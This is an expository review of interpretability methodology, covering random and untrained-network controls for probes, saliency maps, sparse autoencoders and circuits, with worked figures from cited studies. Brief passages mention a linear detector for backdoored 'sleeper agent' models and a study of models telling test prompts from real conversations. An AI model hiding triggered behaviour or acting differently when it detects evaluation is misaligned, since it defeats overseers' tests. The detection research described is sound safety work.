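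## Testing probes and saliency maps against untrained networks

Researchers use untrained networks as controls for probes and for saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that most affect a network's output.

A probe can score well on a trained network even if training didn't teach the network to represent the property. The property may still be recoverable from the input after it passes through almost any network, or the probe may have learned to compute the property from its own labelled examples. Both can also happen with an untrained network, so the probe's score there measures how well it can do for these reasons alone.

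### Running the control

1. Choose the property, the data, the layers and the metric before looking at any results.
2. Copy the architecture and give the copy random weights. Decide whether it keeps the trained embeddings, and report the choice.
3. Run the same inputs through both networks and take activations of the same size from the same layers.
4. Train the same kind of probe on both, with the same examples, and search the same range of settings for each. An untrained network's activations can be much smaller or larger, so a penalty on the probe's weights that suits one network may cripple the probe on the other.
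5. Repeat this for at least 20 random draws of the weights.
6. For every layer, report the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer, the mean and spread for the untrained networks, and the accuracy for the trained one.

Suppose that guessing the majority class scores 60%, a probe on the untrained network scores 91%, and a probe on the trained network scores 97%. The probe on the trained network gains 37 points over guessing, and 31 of them, or 84%, were available without training. Training added only 6 points, but it also cut the error rate from 9% to 3%, a reduction of two thirds. Both descriptions are correct, so a report should give all three accuracies and not just a ratio.

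The comparison usually includes only one trained network. Biderman and colleagues point out that even high-level findings can change with the random seed, so a result from one trained network may not hold for another that differs only in its seed.

### How well untrained networks do

The practice grew out of work on sentence encoders, networks that turn a whole sentence into one vector. *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) introduced ten probing tasks, each with 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences. All the encoders took the same pretrained word vectors as input, so the "untrained" ones had random layers on top of trained embeddings.

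The table shows some results for an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sentence word by word. The trained version learned to translate English into French. The values in the last column are calculated as in the invented example.

| Property | Majority guess | Average of word vectors | Untrained LSTM | Trained LSTM | Share of gain available without training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0% | 89.1% | 89.2% | 89.5% | 99% |
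| Top-level phrase structure | 5.0% | 68.1% | 71.8% | 81.9% | 87% |
| Depth of the parse tree | 17.9% | 37.1% | 46.2% | 51.7% | 84% |
| Whether two clauses have swapped places | 50.0% | 54.8% | 68.3% | 75.4% | 72% |
| Which of 1,000 words occurs | 0.5% | 91.6% | 88.8% | 58.3% | over 100% |

A probe could predict the tense of the main verb without an encoder, from an average of the word vectors, because in 95% of the test sentences that tense was also the most common one in the sentence. Training made the words themselves harder for a probe to recover, presumably because translation doesn't require the encoder to keep them in such a readable form.

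Each architecture needs its own untrained control. An untrained convolutional encoder reached 47.5% on phrase structure, far below the untrained LSTM, although the trained versions of the two were only 4 points apart.

Conneau and colleagues' untrained LSTM scored 73.3% at detecting sentences in which they had replaced a noun or verb with an unsuitable one, slightly higher than the trained LSTM. This puzzled them, and they suspected that the architecture had a useful built-in bias. But in *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) got 49.7%, or chance, from a random LSTM on the same task. They also found that an earlier encoder by Conneau had mixed padding symbols (fillers that make all sentences equally long) into its sentence vectors. This may partly explain the 73.3% score, and if so, testing the untrained network had revealed a quirk of the set-up.

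Wieting and Kiela mainly wanted to see how good a random encoder could get. They tried random projections of word vectors, random LSTMs and echo state networks, a type of random recurrent network, with five seeds each. On ten standard language tasks, the best random encoder averaged 1.7 points below InferSent, which needs a large labelled dataset, and 0.4 points above SkipThought, which took about a month to train. The comparison somewhat favoured the random encoders, because Wieting and Kiela picked the best type for each task and SkipThought used older word vectors.

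Vector size also affected the scores. On a task that sorts questions by type, an average of 300-dimensional word vectors scored 81.5%, while a random projection of the same word vectors to 4,096 dimensions scored 88.8%. A small control can therefore make a large trained encoder look better than it is. Wieting and Kiela recommend using the same number of dimensions, word vectors, classifier and settings for both the trained encoder and the control.

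### Why random networks probe well

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) found the likely reason by training probes on less data. The probes predicted each word's part of speech from the activations of trained and untrained LSTMs. Unlike the sentence encoders, the untrained LSTMs also had random embeddings. The table compares the first LSTM layer of an untrained network with that of a language model trained on 63 million sentences.

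| Labelled data given to the probe | 100% | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word's most frequent tag | 89.9% | 88.6% | 81.8% |
| Untrained LSTM | 93.7% | 90.5% | 74.5% |
| Trained language model | 96.7% | 96.0% | 94.8% |

The untrained network is 3 points behind the trained one with all the data and 20 points behind with 1% of it. With 1%, it also does worse than looking up each word's most frequent tag.

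Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe on the untrained network was memorising words and their neighbours. To test this, they trained probes to identify the word a few positions away from the current one. Probes on the untrained networks did better than probes on any trained network. So random layers preserve the identity of the words, and with enough labelled examples the probe learns which combinations of words go with which tag.

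A random layer almost never maps two different inputs to the same vector, so its output still identifies the input. Even a linear probe can then memorise many labels. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that a linear classifier can produce exactly half of all possible two-way labellings of 2d vectors in general position in d dimensions, and nearly all of them when there are noticeably fewer vectors. A probe on 1,000 activations can therefore sort well over a thousand different words into two groups in almost any way. A few thousand words make up most of ordinary English text, so such a probe can work much like a dictionary.

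### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this memorising directly. For their control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed, random part of speech, so if "cat" was tagged as a verb, it was a verb in every sentence. Knowing about language doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to identify each word and remember its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

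Their tests used ELMo, a 2018 language model with two LSTM layers. On its first layer, a probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on random labels, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech but only 71.2% on random labels, a selectivity of 26 points. Shrinking the larger probe's hidden layer to ten units raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely lowered its accuracy. Dropout, then the usual way to restrain probes, didn't reliably raise selectivity.

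Hewitt and Liang also compared ELMo with an untrained LSTM that received ELMo's trained word embeddings. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 96.3% on the untrained network and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, which on its own suggests that this layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech. But on the control task, the probe scored about 76% on the untrained network and about 65% on ELMo's second layer. Since words are harder to identify from ELMo's second layer, they concluded that the probe had to rely on something the layer had learned. This explanation seems right to me, though it is indirect.

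But selectivity can't replace comparison with an untrained network. The untrained LSTM had a selectivity of 20.6 points with a linear probe, so high selectivity doesn't prove that the layers above the embeddings have learned anything.

Researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies the original method to parts of speech. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts it to language models that reason in writing before they answer. Its probes predict which activations from the reasoning will lead to the right answer when researchers insert them elsewhere. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control therefore gives every position a fixed random label, and another shuffles the real labels among activations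 at the same position. All 50 probes on the layers in the main analysis beat the shuffled-label control.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) objected in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that the control task doesn't look like language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether only the probe can be responsible for a good control score. Its method, which uses a prompt instead of a separate classifier, scored 74.5% on random tags, even though other tests suggested that it learned little by itself. If the probe alone were responsible, it should do as well on any representation, including a random one.

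### Does an untrained network contain less information?

Pimentel and colleagues also had a more basic objection to the way people interpreted probes. The activations are a function of the input, so they can't contain more information about a property than the input does:

I(property; activations) ≤ I(property; input)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits we learn about one thing by knowing the other. If we can reconstruct the input from the activations, the two sides are equal. An untrained network that maps different sentences to different vectors therefore keeps all the information about grammar that the sentences contain, and a trained network can at best match it. Every probe gives a lower bound on this information, so on this view we should use the best probe we can find, and it makes no sense to prefer a weak one.

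The inequality is correct, but I don't think it answers the question most people use probes to answer. An encrypted letter contains as much information as the original for someone with unlimited computing power, but the later layers of a network can do only limited computation, and so can a linear probe. A theory of "usable information" by Yilun Xu and co-workers (2020) accounts for this by measuring information relative to a restricted set of predictors, so processing an input can increase its usable information.

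Zining Zhu and Frank Rudzicz replied to Pimentel and colleagues in 2020. They argued that the distinction between a rich representation and a probe that learns the task holds in information theory too. They also showed that control tasks have the same error, up to irrelevant terms, as the alternative Pimentel and colleagues proposed, which compares activations with a simplified version of themselves. Pimentel later co-wrote a paper evaluating probes by the trade-off between accuracy and complexity, so the two sides' views were not very far apart by the end of 2020.

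### Counting the effort

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) presents a way to measure how easily a probe can extract a property. In its setup, two people both have the activations, but only one has the labels and has to send them to the other. With K possible labels, the sender transmits a small first batch at log₂ K bits per label. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use it to compress the next batch. A label takes −log₂ p bits if the probe gives it probability p. They retrain after each batch until the receiver has all the labels.

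With 45 parts of speech, encoding a label takes about 5.5 bits without a probe and 0.04 bits when the probe gives the right tag a probability of 97%. If the probe learns the property from a few examples, almost all the labels take few bits. If it needs half the dataset, it may end up just as accurate, but the total description length will be much greater. Description length therefore captures the effect that Zhang and Bowman found by reducing the data.

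On ELMo's embedding layer, a probe predicted Hewitt and Liang's random tags more accurately than the real ones (96.3% against 93.7%). But the description length, the number of bits needed to send the tags, was 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. In this case, only description length ranked the two correctly. Changing the probe's size or random seed also changed description length much less than accuracy.

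Voita and Titov then kept ELMo's embeddings and replaced all the weights above them with random orthonormal matrices, which preserve lengths and angles. For parts of speech, accuracy on the first layer fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, while the code length grew from 192 to 294 kilobits. For labelling phrases, accuracy fell from 86.4% to 77.6% and the code length almost doubled.

The trained network didn't always give the shorter code. With a different coding method, a probe that tells whether two expressions refer to the same thing needed 56.8 kilobits on ELMo's second layer and 54.3 on the random version, although the probe on the random version was less accurate.

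How much of the trained network's saving a random network achieves depends heavily on the baseline. Sending the part-of-speech labels without any probe takes about 11,300 kilobits, and measured from that baseline, the re-randomised ELMo achieves 99% of the trained network's saving. With a probe on the embeddings alone, sending the labels takes 462 kilobits. If that is the baseline, the random layers achieve only 62% of the trained network's saving.

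### Untrained controls for language models since 2025

Recent results differ widely, largely because they test for different kinds of properties. The results in *Inside the Loop* (2026) are at one extreme. The paper studies small transformers that have to follow a chain of links from node to node, and it uses probes to read off the intermediate nodes. On an untrained transformer, the probes stayed within 0.008 of chance accuracy. This makes sense because no single token reveals an intermediate node, and neither a random network nor a simple probe follows the links needed to find one.

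An untrained network can produce much of the signal measured in a trained one, even though it has learned nothing. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) looks for signs that a language model has memorised certain texts. In Pythia-70M, a small model, its measure averaged 0.323 over the transformer layers. In a randomly initialised copy, it averaged 0.188, about three fifths as much. But the random network's signal peaked in the first layer and had vanished by the sixth, where the trained model's was still 0.241. The study therefore bases its claims on the deep layers. The comparison used only seven texts, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact fraction, but it shows why the average over layers was misleading.

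*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) tests larger models, using a method for finding meaningful features in a model's raw activations. It scores features by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing scores 0.5. The untrained versions of Qwen 3.5-4B, Gemma 3-4B and Mistral 7B scored between 0.60 and 0.68, and the trained ones between 0.76 and 0.84. So between a third and a half of the trained models' advantage over guessing was present without training. The study attributes this to similarities between token embeddings that survive random layers. It used only one random seed, so it doesn't measure how much the untrained scores vary.

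Many studies use controls that are easier to run than an untrained network but rule out fewer explanations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for a direction in activation space that separates test prompts from real conversations, and compared it with random directions, which had AUROCs close to 0.5. But random directions would score close to 0.5 even if the prompts differed only in some superficial way. Suppose the two groups are 3 standard deviations apart along one direction in a 4,096-dimensional space, with equal noise in every dimension. That direction has an AUROC of about 0.98, while a typical random one differs from 0.5 by only about 0.01. Fitting a new probe to an untrained network would be a better test of whether the wording of the prompts is enough to separate them.

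Randomly assigned labels can be an even weaker control. *To See or To Please* (2026) reports that probes could tell almost perfectly whether a vision-language model had received the full image, while probes trained on random labels stayed at chance. But every example got its own random label, so memorising the labels could not help a probe on new examples, and it would have scored at chance on any network. Hewitt and Liang avoided this problem by assigning the random labels to words, which recur in the test data.

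The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing probes with ones trained on random representations and using the simplest probe that works. It also describes a linear detector that researchers at Anthropic built for "sleeper agents", models with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger sets off. The detector recognised triggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99. Whether part of the signal would be there without training matters less in this case, because a detector's usefulness depends on its error rate on new inputs.

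### The case for null hypotheses

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers should treat every explanation of a network as a statistical estimate and test it against an explicit null hypothesis. Its experiments compared each model with 100 randomised copies. In one experiment, probes trained on layers of BERT, a language model from 2018, judged whether film reviews were positive. The probes did far better than guessing on every layer of the pretrained model, but on no layer did their results differ significantly from those on the untrained copies. At the 5% level, this means that for each layer at least five of the 100 untrained copies did as well or better. For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers differed significantly from the untrained copies.

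A third experiment used Pythia-160M's representations of place names to predict latitude and longitude. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance. That figure fell to 38% after a pass through random layers, and the pretrained layers did slightly better than the random ones. By the last layers, the improvement was still modest, but it amounted to about 25 standard deviations because the random networks all scored nearly the same. A report should therefore give the size of the difference as well as its significance.

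If we test each of BERT's 13 layers (including the embeddings) at the 5% level, we can easily get a false positive somewhere, which is the same problem that made the salmon's brain seem responsive. The simplest correction divides 5% by 13, but reaching such a small p-value takes at least 259 null networks. Comparing the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each null network again needs only 20.

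*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many of the field's better methods, such as restricted probes and random baselines, are themselves statistical remedies. This is its reply to the objection that interpretability needs better methods more than it needs statistics. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses, not test them. It also calls beating a random network a low bar. Suppose a network computes "A or B", where A and B are both copies of the input. An explanation that mentions only A predicts the output perfectly, and so does one that mentions only B. Both would beat a random network, so the test gives no reason to prefer either.

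When a probe scores higher on the trained network than on an untrained one, we can conclude that training made the property easier to read from the activations, but not that the network uses it. To test whether the network uses it, researchers have to intervene, for example by removing the probe's direction from the activations and checking whether the network's behaviour changes. When the probe scores no higher on the trained network, its score is no evidence that training put the property there. The network may still have learned the property, as ELMo's second layer probably had, and a control task or a measure of description length may reveal this when accuracy doesn't.

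### Randomising the network under a saliency map

A saliency map gives every pixel of an image a number meant to show how much the pixel matters to the network's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. People tend to judge these maps by whether they highlight the right object, but a map could do that regardless of what the network has learned.

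Julius Adebayo, Justin Gilmer and colleagues proposed a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Their cascading randomisation works as follows:

1. Compute the map for a trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random ones and compute the map again.
3. Also randomise the layer below, compute the map again, and continue down to the first layer.
4. At each stage, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

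If a saliency map explains what a trained network does, it should change as the network's learned weights are replaced with random ones. Adebayo and colleagues tested this on Inception v3, a large image classifier, and on smaller networks. Plain gradients passed, as did Grad-CAM, which weights the activation maps of a late layer by their effect on the output. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed when the higher layers became random. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM, also failed. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels and compared their maps with those of normally trained networks.

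Random-network theory helps to explain the failure. Starting with a small random convolutional network, Weili Nie, Yang Zhang and Ankit Patel showed in 2018 that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image. This is why its maps look sharp and convincing regardless of the network's output.

### Disputes over the randomisation test

The result of the test can depend on the images. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argued that the tasks in the original study were a confounder. The trained and randomised networks receive the same image, which can make their maps similar even if the method responds to the weights. Using simple tasks they designed, Yona and Greenfeld found that some of the original conclusions may have come from the tasks rather than the methods.

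A toy calculation shows how this happens, and how much the measure of similarity matters. Take an image in which 20% of the pixels are white (value 1) and the rest are black (value 0). Two linear networks each have one weight per pixel, drawn independently from a Gaussian, and the saliency method multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value. Both maps are therefore zero wherever the image is black. If we keep the signs, the correlation between the maps is about zero, and the method passes the test. If we take absolute values, as people often do to display a map, the correlation is 0.58, and the same method appears insensitive to the network's weights.

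Alexander Binder, Leander Weber and colleagues (2023) raised a further problem in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. A channel with large activations will probably still contribute a lot to the output when the weights above it are random. A map that accurately describes the partly randomised network should therefore keep some of its original structure, but the test penalises it for doing so.

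They also showed that uninformative maps can get excellent scores. If a method produces new random noise every time, its maps have nothing in common before and after randomisation, so it passes perfectly. Passing therefore shows only that the map changes when the weights do, not which of two passing methods is more faithful. Failing is more informative, as long as the maps before and after randomisation don't resemble each other because of the image or the similarity measure. A map that stays the same when the upper layers become random can't explain anything those layers learned.

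Anna Hedström and co-workers tried to repair the test in 2024. One of their versions randomises the whole network and checks whether the maps become more complex, rather than comparing the maps themselves. Complexity should rise because the network no longer responds to anything in particular. A random noise generator fails this version because its maps are equally complex before and after.

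## Testing sparse autoencoders and circuits against random models

A probe can only find properties that someone has thought to label, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is supposed to find a network's features without labels. Researchers therefore usually have no list of right answers to check an SAE against. They judge it by indirect scores, which makes random controls especially useful.

### How researchers train and score an SAE

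An SAE turns an activation vector a into a longer list of latents f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from them:

f = ReLU( E(a − b) + c )

â = Df + b

The encoder matrix E determines which activations switch a latent on. Each latent also has a column in the decoder matrix D, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction â. The vectors b and c are offsets. In the common version described by Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, training minimises

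|a − â|² + λ · (sum of the latents)

over many activations, and every column of D has length 1. Without this restriction, training could lower the penalty for free by shrinking the latents and lengthening the columns. A TopK SAE has no penalty and simply keeps the k largest latents for each input. SAEs usually have many more latents than the activation vector has entries, because of the superposition hypothesis. It holds that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, as directions of which only a few are active at a time.

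The most basic score is explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average activation. A few huge activations can dominate this score. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), standard SAEs on the language model GPT-2 left only 0.7% of the total variance unexplained, but 14.9% of the variance that the study counts as content.

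Recovered loss measures how well the language model works when the SAE's reconstruction replaces a layer's real activations. Suppose the model's normal loss is 3.0, setting the layer's activations to zero raises it to 11.0, and using the reconstruction raises it only to 3.4. The SAE then recovers 1 − 0.4/8.0, or 95%, of the loss.

Neither score measures whether the latents mean anything to people. To test this, researchers show a language model texts on which a latent is active, ask it to describe the latent, and test the description on other texts. In a test called fuzzing, they mark tokens in each text, and a language model judges from the description whether the latent is active on the marked tokens. The result is an AUROC, so guessing scores 0.5. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 latents this way costs about $1,300, compared with about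 $200,000 for earlier methods.

### Scores for trained and random transformers

Heap and colleagues first posted their study in January 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and gave the January 2026 revision a more careful title about metrics. They trained SAEs on five Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, using 100 million tokens of text for each SAE. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the activation vector has entries, with 32 latents active at a time.

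They compared each trained model with two re-randomised copies (one kept the trained embeddings), the model at its original initialisation, and the trained model given a new random vector for every token. They sampled 100 latents from each SAE and used Llama 3.1 70B to write and test an explanation of each.

For Pythia-6.9B, the curves for the trained model and the three random ones overlap, while the curve for random token vectors stays close to 0.5. The appendix has individual results for 16 latents from each version, two from every fourth layer. The table shows averages of these results and also includes token entropy, which measures how many different tokens a latent responds to.

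| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Score, layers 0–12 | Score, layers 16–28 | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Re-randomised | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Re-randomised, trained embeddings kept | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Original initialisation | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Trained, random token vectors | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

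Each average covers only eight latents, so differences of a few points mean little. Still, the random networks score higher in the later layers, where we would expect a trained network's most abstract features.

The random networks score well because their latents tend to respond to a single token, which makes descriptions of them easy to write and check. In the re-randomised model, for example, one latent in layer 24 responds to "vegetables" and scores 0.96. In the copy with trained embeddings, a latent in layer 28 responds to the ampersand and scores a perfect 1.00.

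A high score doesn't guarantee a correct description, either. One latent in the re-randomised model scores 0.946 with the description "Polite expressions of gratitude", but its five example texts actually share the letters "cou", as in "couple" and "parcourez". A latent with a clear theme can also score lower. All five examples for a latent in layer 28 of the trained model mention the company Procter & Gamble, but the description is only about word fragments, and the score is 0.713.

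Random networks did noticeably worse than trained ones in the smallest models, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. On Pythia-160M, increasing the number of SAE latents from about 12,000 to about 98,000 hardly changed the scores, so the gap can't have narrowed only because larger SAEs have room for a separate latent for each of Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens.

The explanation score didn't reliably separate good SAEs from bad ones. On Pythia-1B, SAEs with only twice as many latents as activations, and four latents active at a time, reconstructed the activations much worse than the standard ones, but their explanations scored about the same. Reconstruction scores detected the poor SAEs but were broadly similar for trained and random networks. Recovered loss can't settle the comparison because a random network has hardly any performance to recover.

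### Which tokens a latent responds to

Token entropy was the one measure that clearly separated the trained models from the random ones. Take the texts on which a latent is most active, and let p_t be the share of its total activation that falls on token t. The entropy is then

H = −Σ p_t log p_t,

which is zero if the latent responds to only one token. In the trained models it rises with depth, while in the random models it stays low throughout.

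Only the trained network has latents that respond to many tokens and still fit their descriptions. Entropy is also high in the network with random token vectors, but its latents respond to an unexplainable mixture of tokens, so high entropy alone doesn't show learning. Among the individual results for Pythia-6.9B, six of the trained network's 16 latents have an entropy above 0.4 and a score above 0.75, including latents for numbers used as identifiers and for the surnames of film actors. None of the 64 latents from the other four versions meets both conditions. We chose these cut-offs after seeing the data, so they suit it, but Heap and colleagues' plots of the larger samples show the same pattern.

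Token entropy is only a rough measure of abstraction. A latent for "bank" meaning a riverbank would have an entropy of zero, although the network has to use context to recognise that meaning. The Procter & Gamble latent has an entropy of 0.42, probably in part because the tokeniser splits the name into pieces. Comparing the average entropies of trained and random networks is therefore more reliable than judging any single latent by its entropy.

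### How random layers keep or create sparse structure

Heap and colleagues used toy models to examine whether random layers preserve sparse structure already in the input or add some of their own. To see how a layer could preserve it, suppose an input is x = Dz, where the columns of D are feature directions and z lists how active each feature is, with most entries zero. Multiplying x by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, so the same few features are active and only their directions have changed. An SAE can therefore be used to look for them in the output, just as in the input.

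To include the nonlinearity, they generated data from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and passed it through a random ReLU network with one hidden layer. They trained SAEs with different sparsity penalties on the data before and after the network, and on Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance. Before the network, SAEs needed far less activity to explain the structured data than the noise, but the difference was much smaller after it. So the random network also made the noise easier to describe sparsely.

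GloVe word vectors, which place words with similar uses close together, also became easier to describe sparsely after passing through a random network. Both effects could therefore contribute to the results for Pythia, and Heap and colleagues did not determine which matters more.

Most of the single-token latents may simply reflect fixed token embeddings. In an ordinary transformer, even a random one, a token has the same input vector every time it occurs, and residual connections carry that vector through all the layers. Each activation is then roughly one vector from a fixed list plus some context, which suits an SAE very well. If each occurrence of a token gets a new random vector instead, there is no fixed list, and the explanation scores fall to chance.

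### Where trained networks clearly won

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) had already reported single-token latents in a random network. It decomposed a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer into more than 4,000 features, and did the same for a copy with random weights. Many of the copy's latents responded to one token, such as "file" or "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary selections of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't find sensible descriptions for them. According to Heap and colleagues, the automatic scores also separated the two networks in that study, which fits their own finding that the gap is wider in small models.

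In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) evaluated SAEs without using written descriptions of latents. They used language models trained on the move lists of chess and Othello games, for which a program can check whether a latent matches a fact such as "there is a knight on F3". SAEs recovered much more of this structure from trained models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues caution that language is different because its concepts are often rare, while a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare.

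The type of feature probably matters at least as much. A knight may have reached F3 twenty moves ago, so a latent can't detect it there from the current token alone. The network has to track the position across moves. A random network fails at this for the same reason that probes failed on untrained networks when the task was to follow a chain of links.

Researchers who work on SAEs mostly accepted Heap and colleagues' results but thought the scores were at fault. The LessWrong discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* quotes Leo Gao, who had led work on training large SAEs, as willing to "strongly bet" that features from random networks are much worse in quality. Another commenter pointed out that the paper's sample features from random networks were all single-token features, and that trained models have features for a token's position in the text. Heap and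 colleagues say that they are criticising the average scores, and that SAEs may well capture things in trained networks that random ones lack.

### Randomising the SAE instead of the network

A different control leaves the trained network unchanged and randomises part of the SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested four types of SAE on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, three types explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features; BatchTopK, for example, found three. The TopK SAE found 99.9%, so the task was possible.

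When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features, while the others found only 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones. A good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the features used to build the activations.

For real activations nobody has the list of features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three handicapped ones:

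- With a frozen decoder, the directions in D stay random.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can change, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- With a frozen encoder, the projections that switch latents on stay random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B language model. Probing accuracy is the accuracy of a probe that uses only the latent most associated with a concept, such as positive sentiment. Guessing would score 0.5.

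| SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE had an automatic explanation score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that random baselines match trained SAEs, so a high score on the usual metrics does not establish that an SAE has found meaningful features.

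The results support a somewhat weaker conclusion. The study's summary compares the trained SAE with the best baseline on each measure, but no single baseline came close to the trained SAE on all of them. With three training runs each, the fully trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, better probing accuracy in 21 and better editing scores in 20. Three runs are too few to treat a non-significant difference as evidence that the trained SAEs and the baselines perform equally well.

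The soft-frozen decoder, which did best overall, is far from random. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any other direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen latent has practically no chance of pointing exactly at a given feature, but a cosine of 0.6 is about 30 times the chance level and may be enough for a good score.

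Both versions with a restricted decoder also leave the encoder free to learn, and the encoder determines which texts activate a latent. The SAE with a frozen encoder is therefore the most relevant control for the explanation score, and it scored much lower than the fully trained SAE. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, while the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90.

In the editing test, researchers replace some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", using a trained mask to choose which ones. The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing one fact and at leaving the others alone, so the baseline is about 0.5, which is what an edit that does nothing would score. On Llama-3-8B, one SAE with a frozen decoder failed completely, with an explained variance of zero, but still scored 0.485, compared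 with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. All the SAEs scored between about 0.48 and 0.54 on Llama and on layer 19 of Gemma, so those similar scores mostly reflect edits that barely worked.

On layer 12 of Gemma, however, trained and soft-frozen SAEs did edit equally well. Makelov and colleagues had pointed out in 2024 that even random features allow good edits if one may change enough of them, which may explain this result. Their test therefore counts how many features an edit changes. On the Mary-and-John task described below, the SAEs they tested found interpretable features but were worse at controlling the model than dictionaries built from labelled examples.

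All the handicapped SAEs still receive activations from a trained network. A random direction may pick up sentiment in Gemma because Gemma has learned to represent sentiment prominently. The results therefore cast doubt on the claim that an SAE's directions are the network's own units, but not on the claim that the network has learned features. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs. They recommend training the handicapped versions alongside any new type of SAE and reporting the gap on every measure.

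These two kinds of control show that neither a high explanation score nor a good reconstruction is enough to establish that an SAE has found features the network learned. The board games and the trained models' latents that respond to many tokens are good evidence that training creates features beyond single tokens. A claim about one latent needs more specific evidence, such as showing that intervening on it changes the model's behaviour more than intervening on an equally active latent from a handicapped SAE.

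### Testing circuits against random subgraphs

A proposed circuit is a small part of a network thought to be responsible for some behaviour. In the best-known example, GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Kevin Wang and co-workers traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Some heads detect the repeated name, and others, called name movers, copy the remaining name to the output.

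The simplest random control works like this:

1. Replace the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over many sentences.
2. Measure how strongly the model still prefers "Mary" to "John", as a share of the preference in the intact model.
3. Do the same for many random sets of 26 heads.
4. Count how many do at least as well as the circuit, and turn this into a p-value as for probes.

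A circuit can pass this test even if it includes useless heads. Wang and co-workers identified three main name movers, and a random set of 26 heads contains all three only about once in 190 draws. Most random sets therefore lack an essential part, so a circuit with the three name movers and many useless heads could easily beat them. To find the useless heads, researchers have to remove the circuit's components one at a time and check whether each removal has a larger effect than removing a random component.

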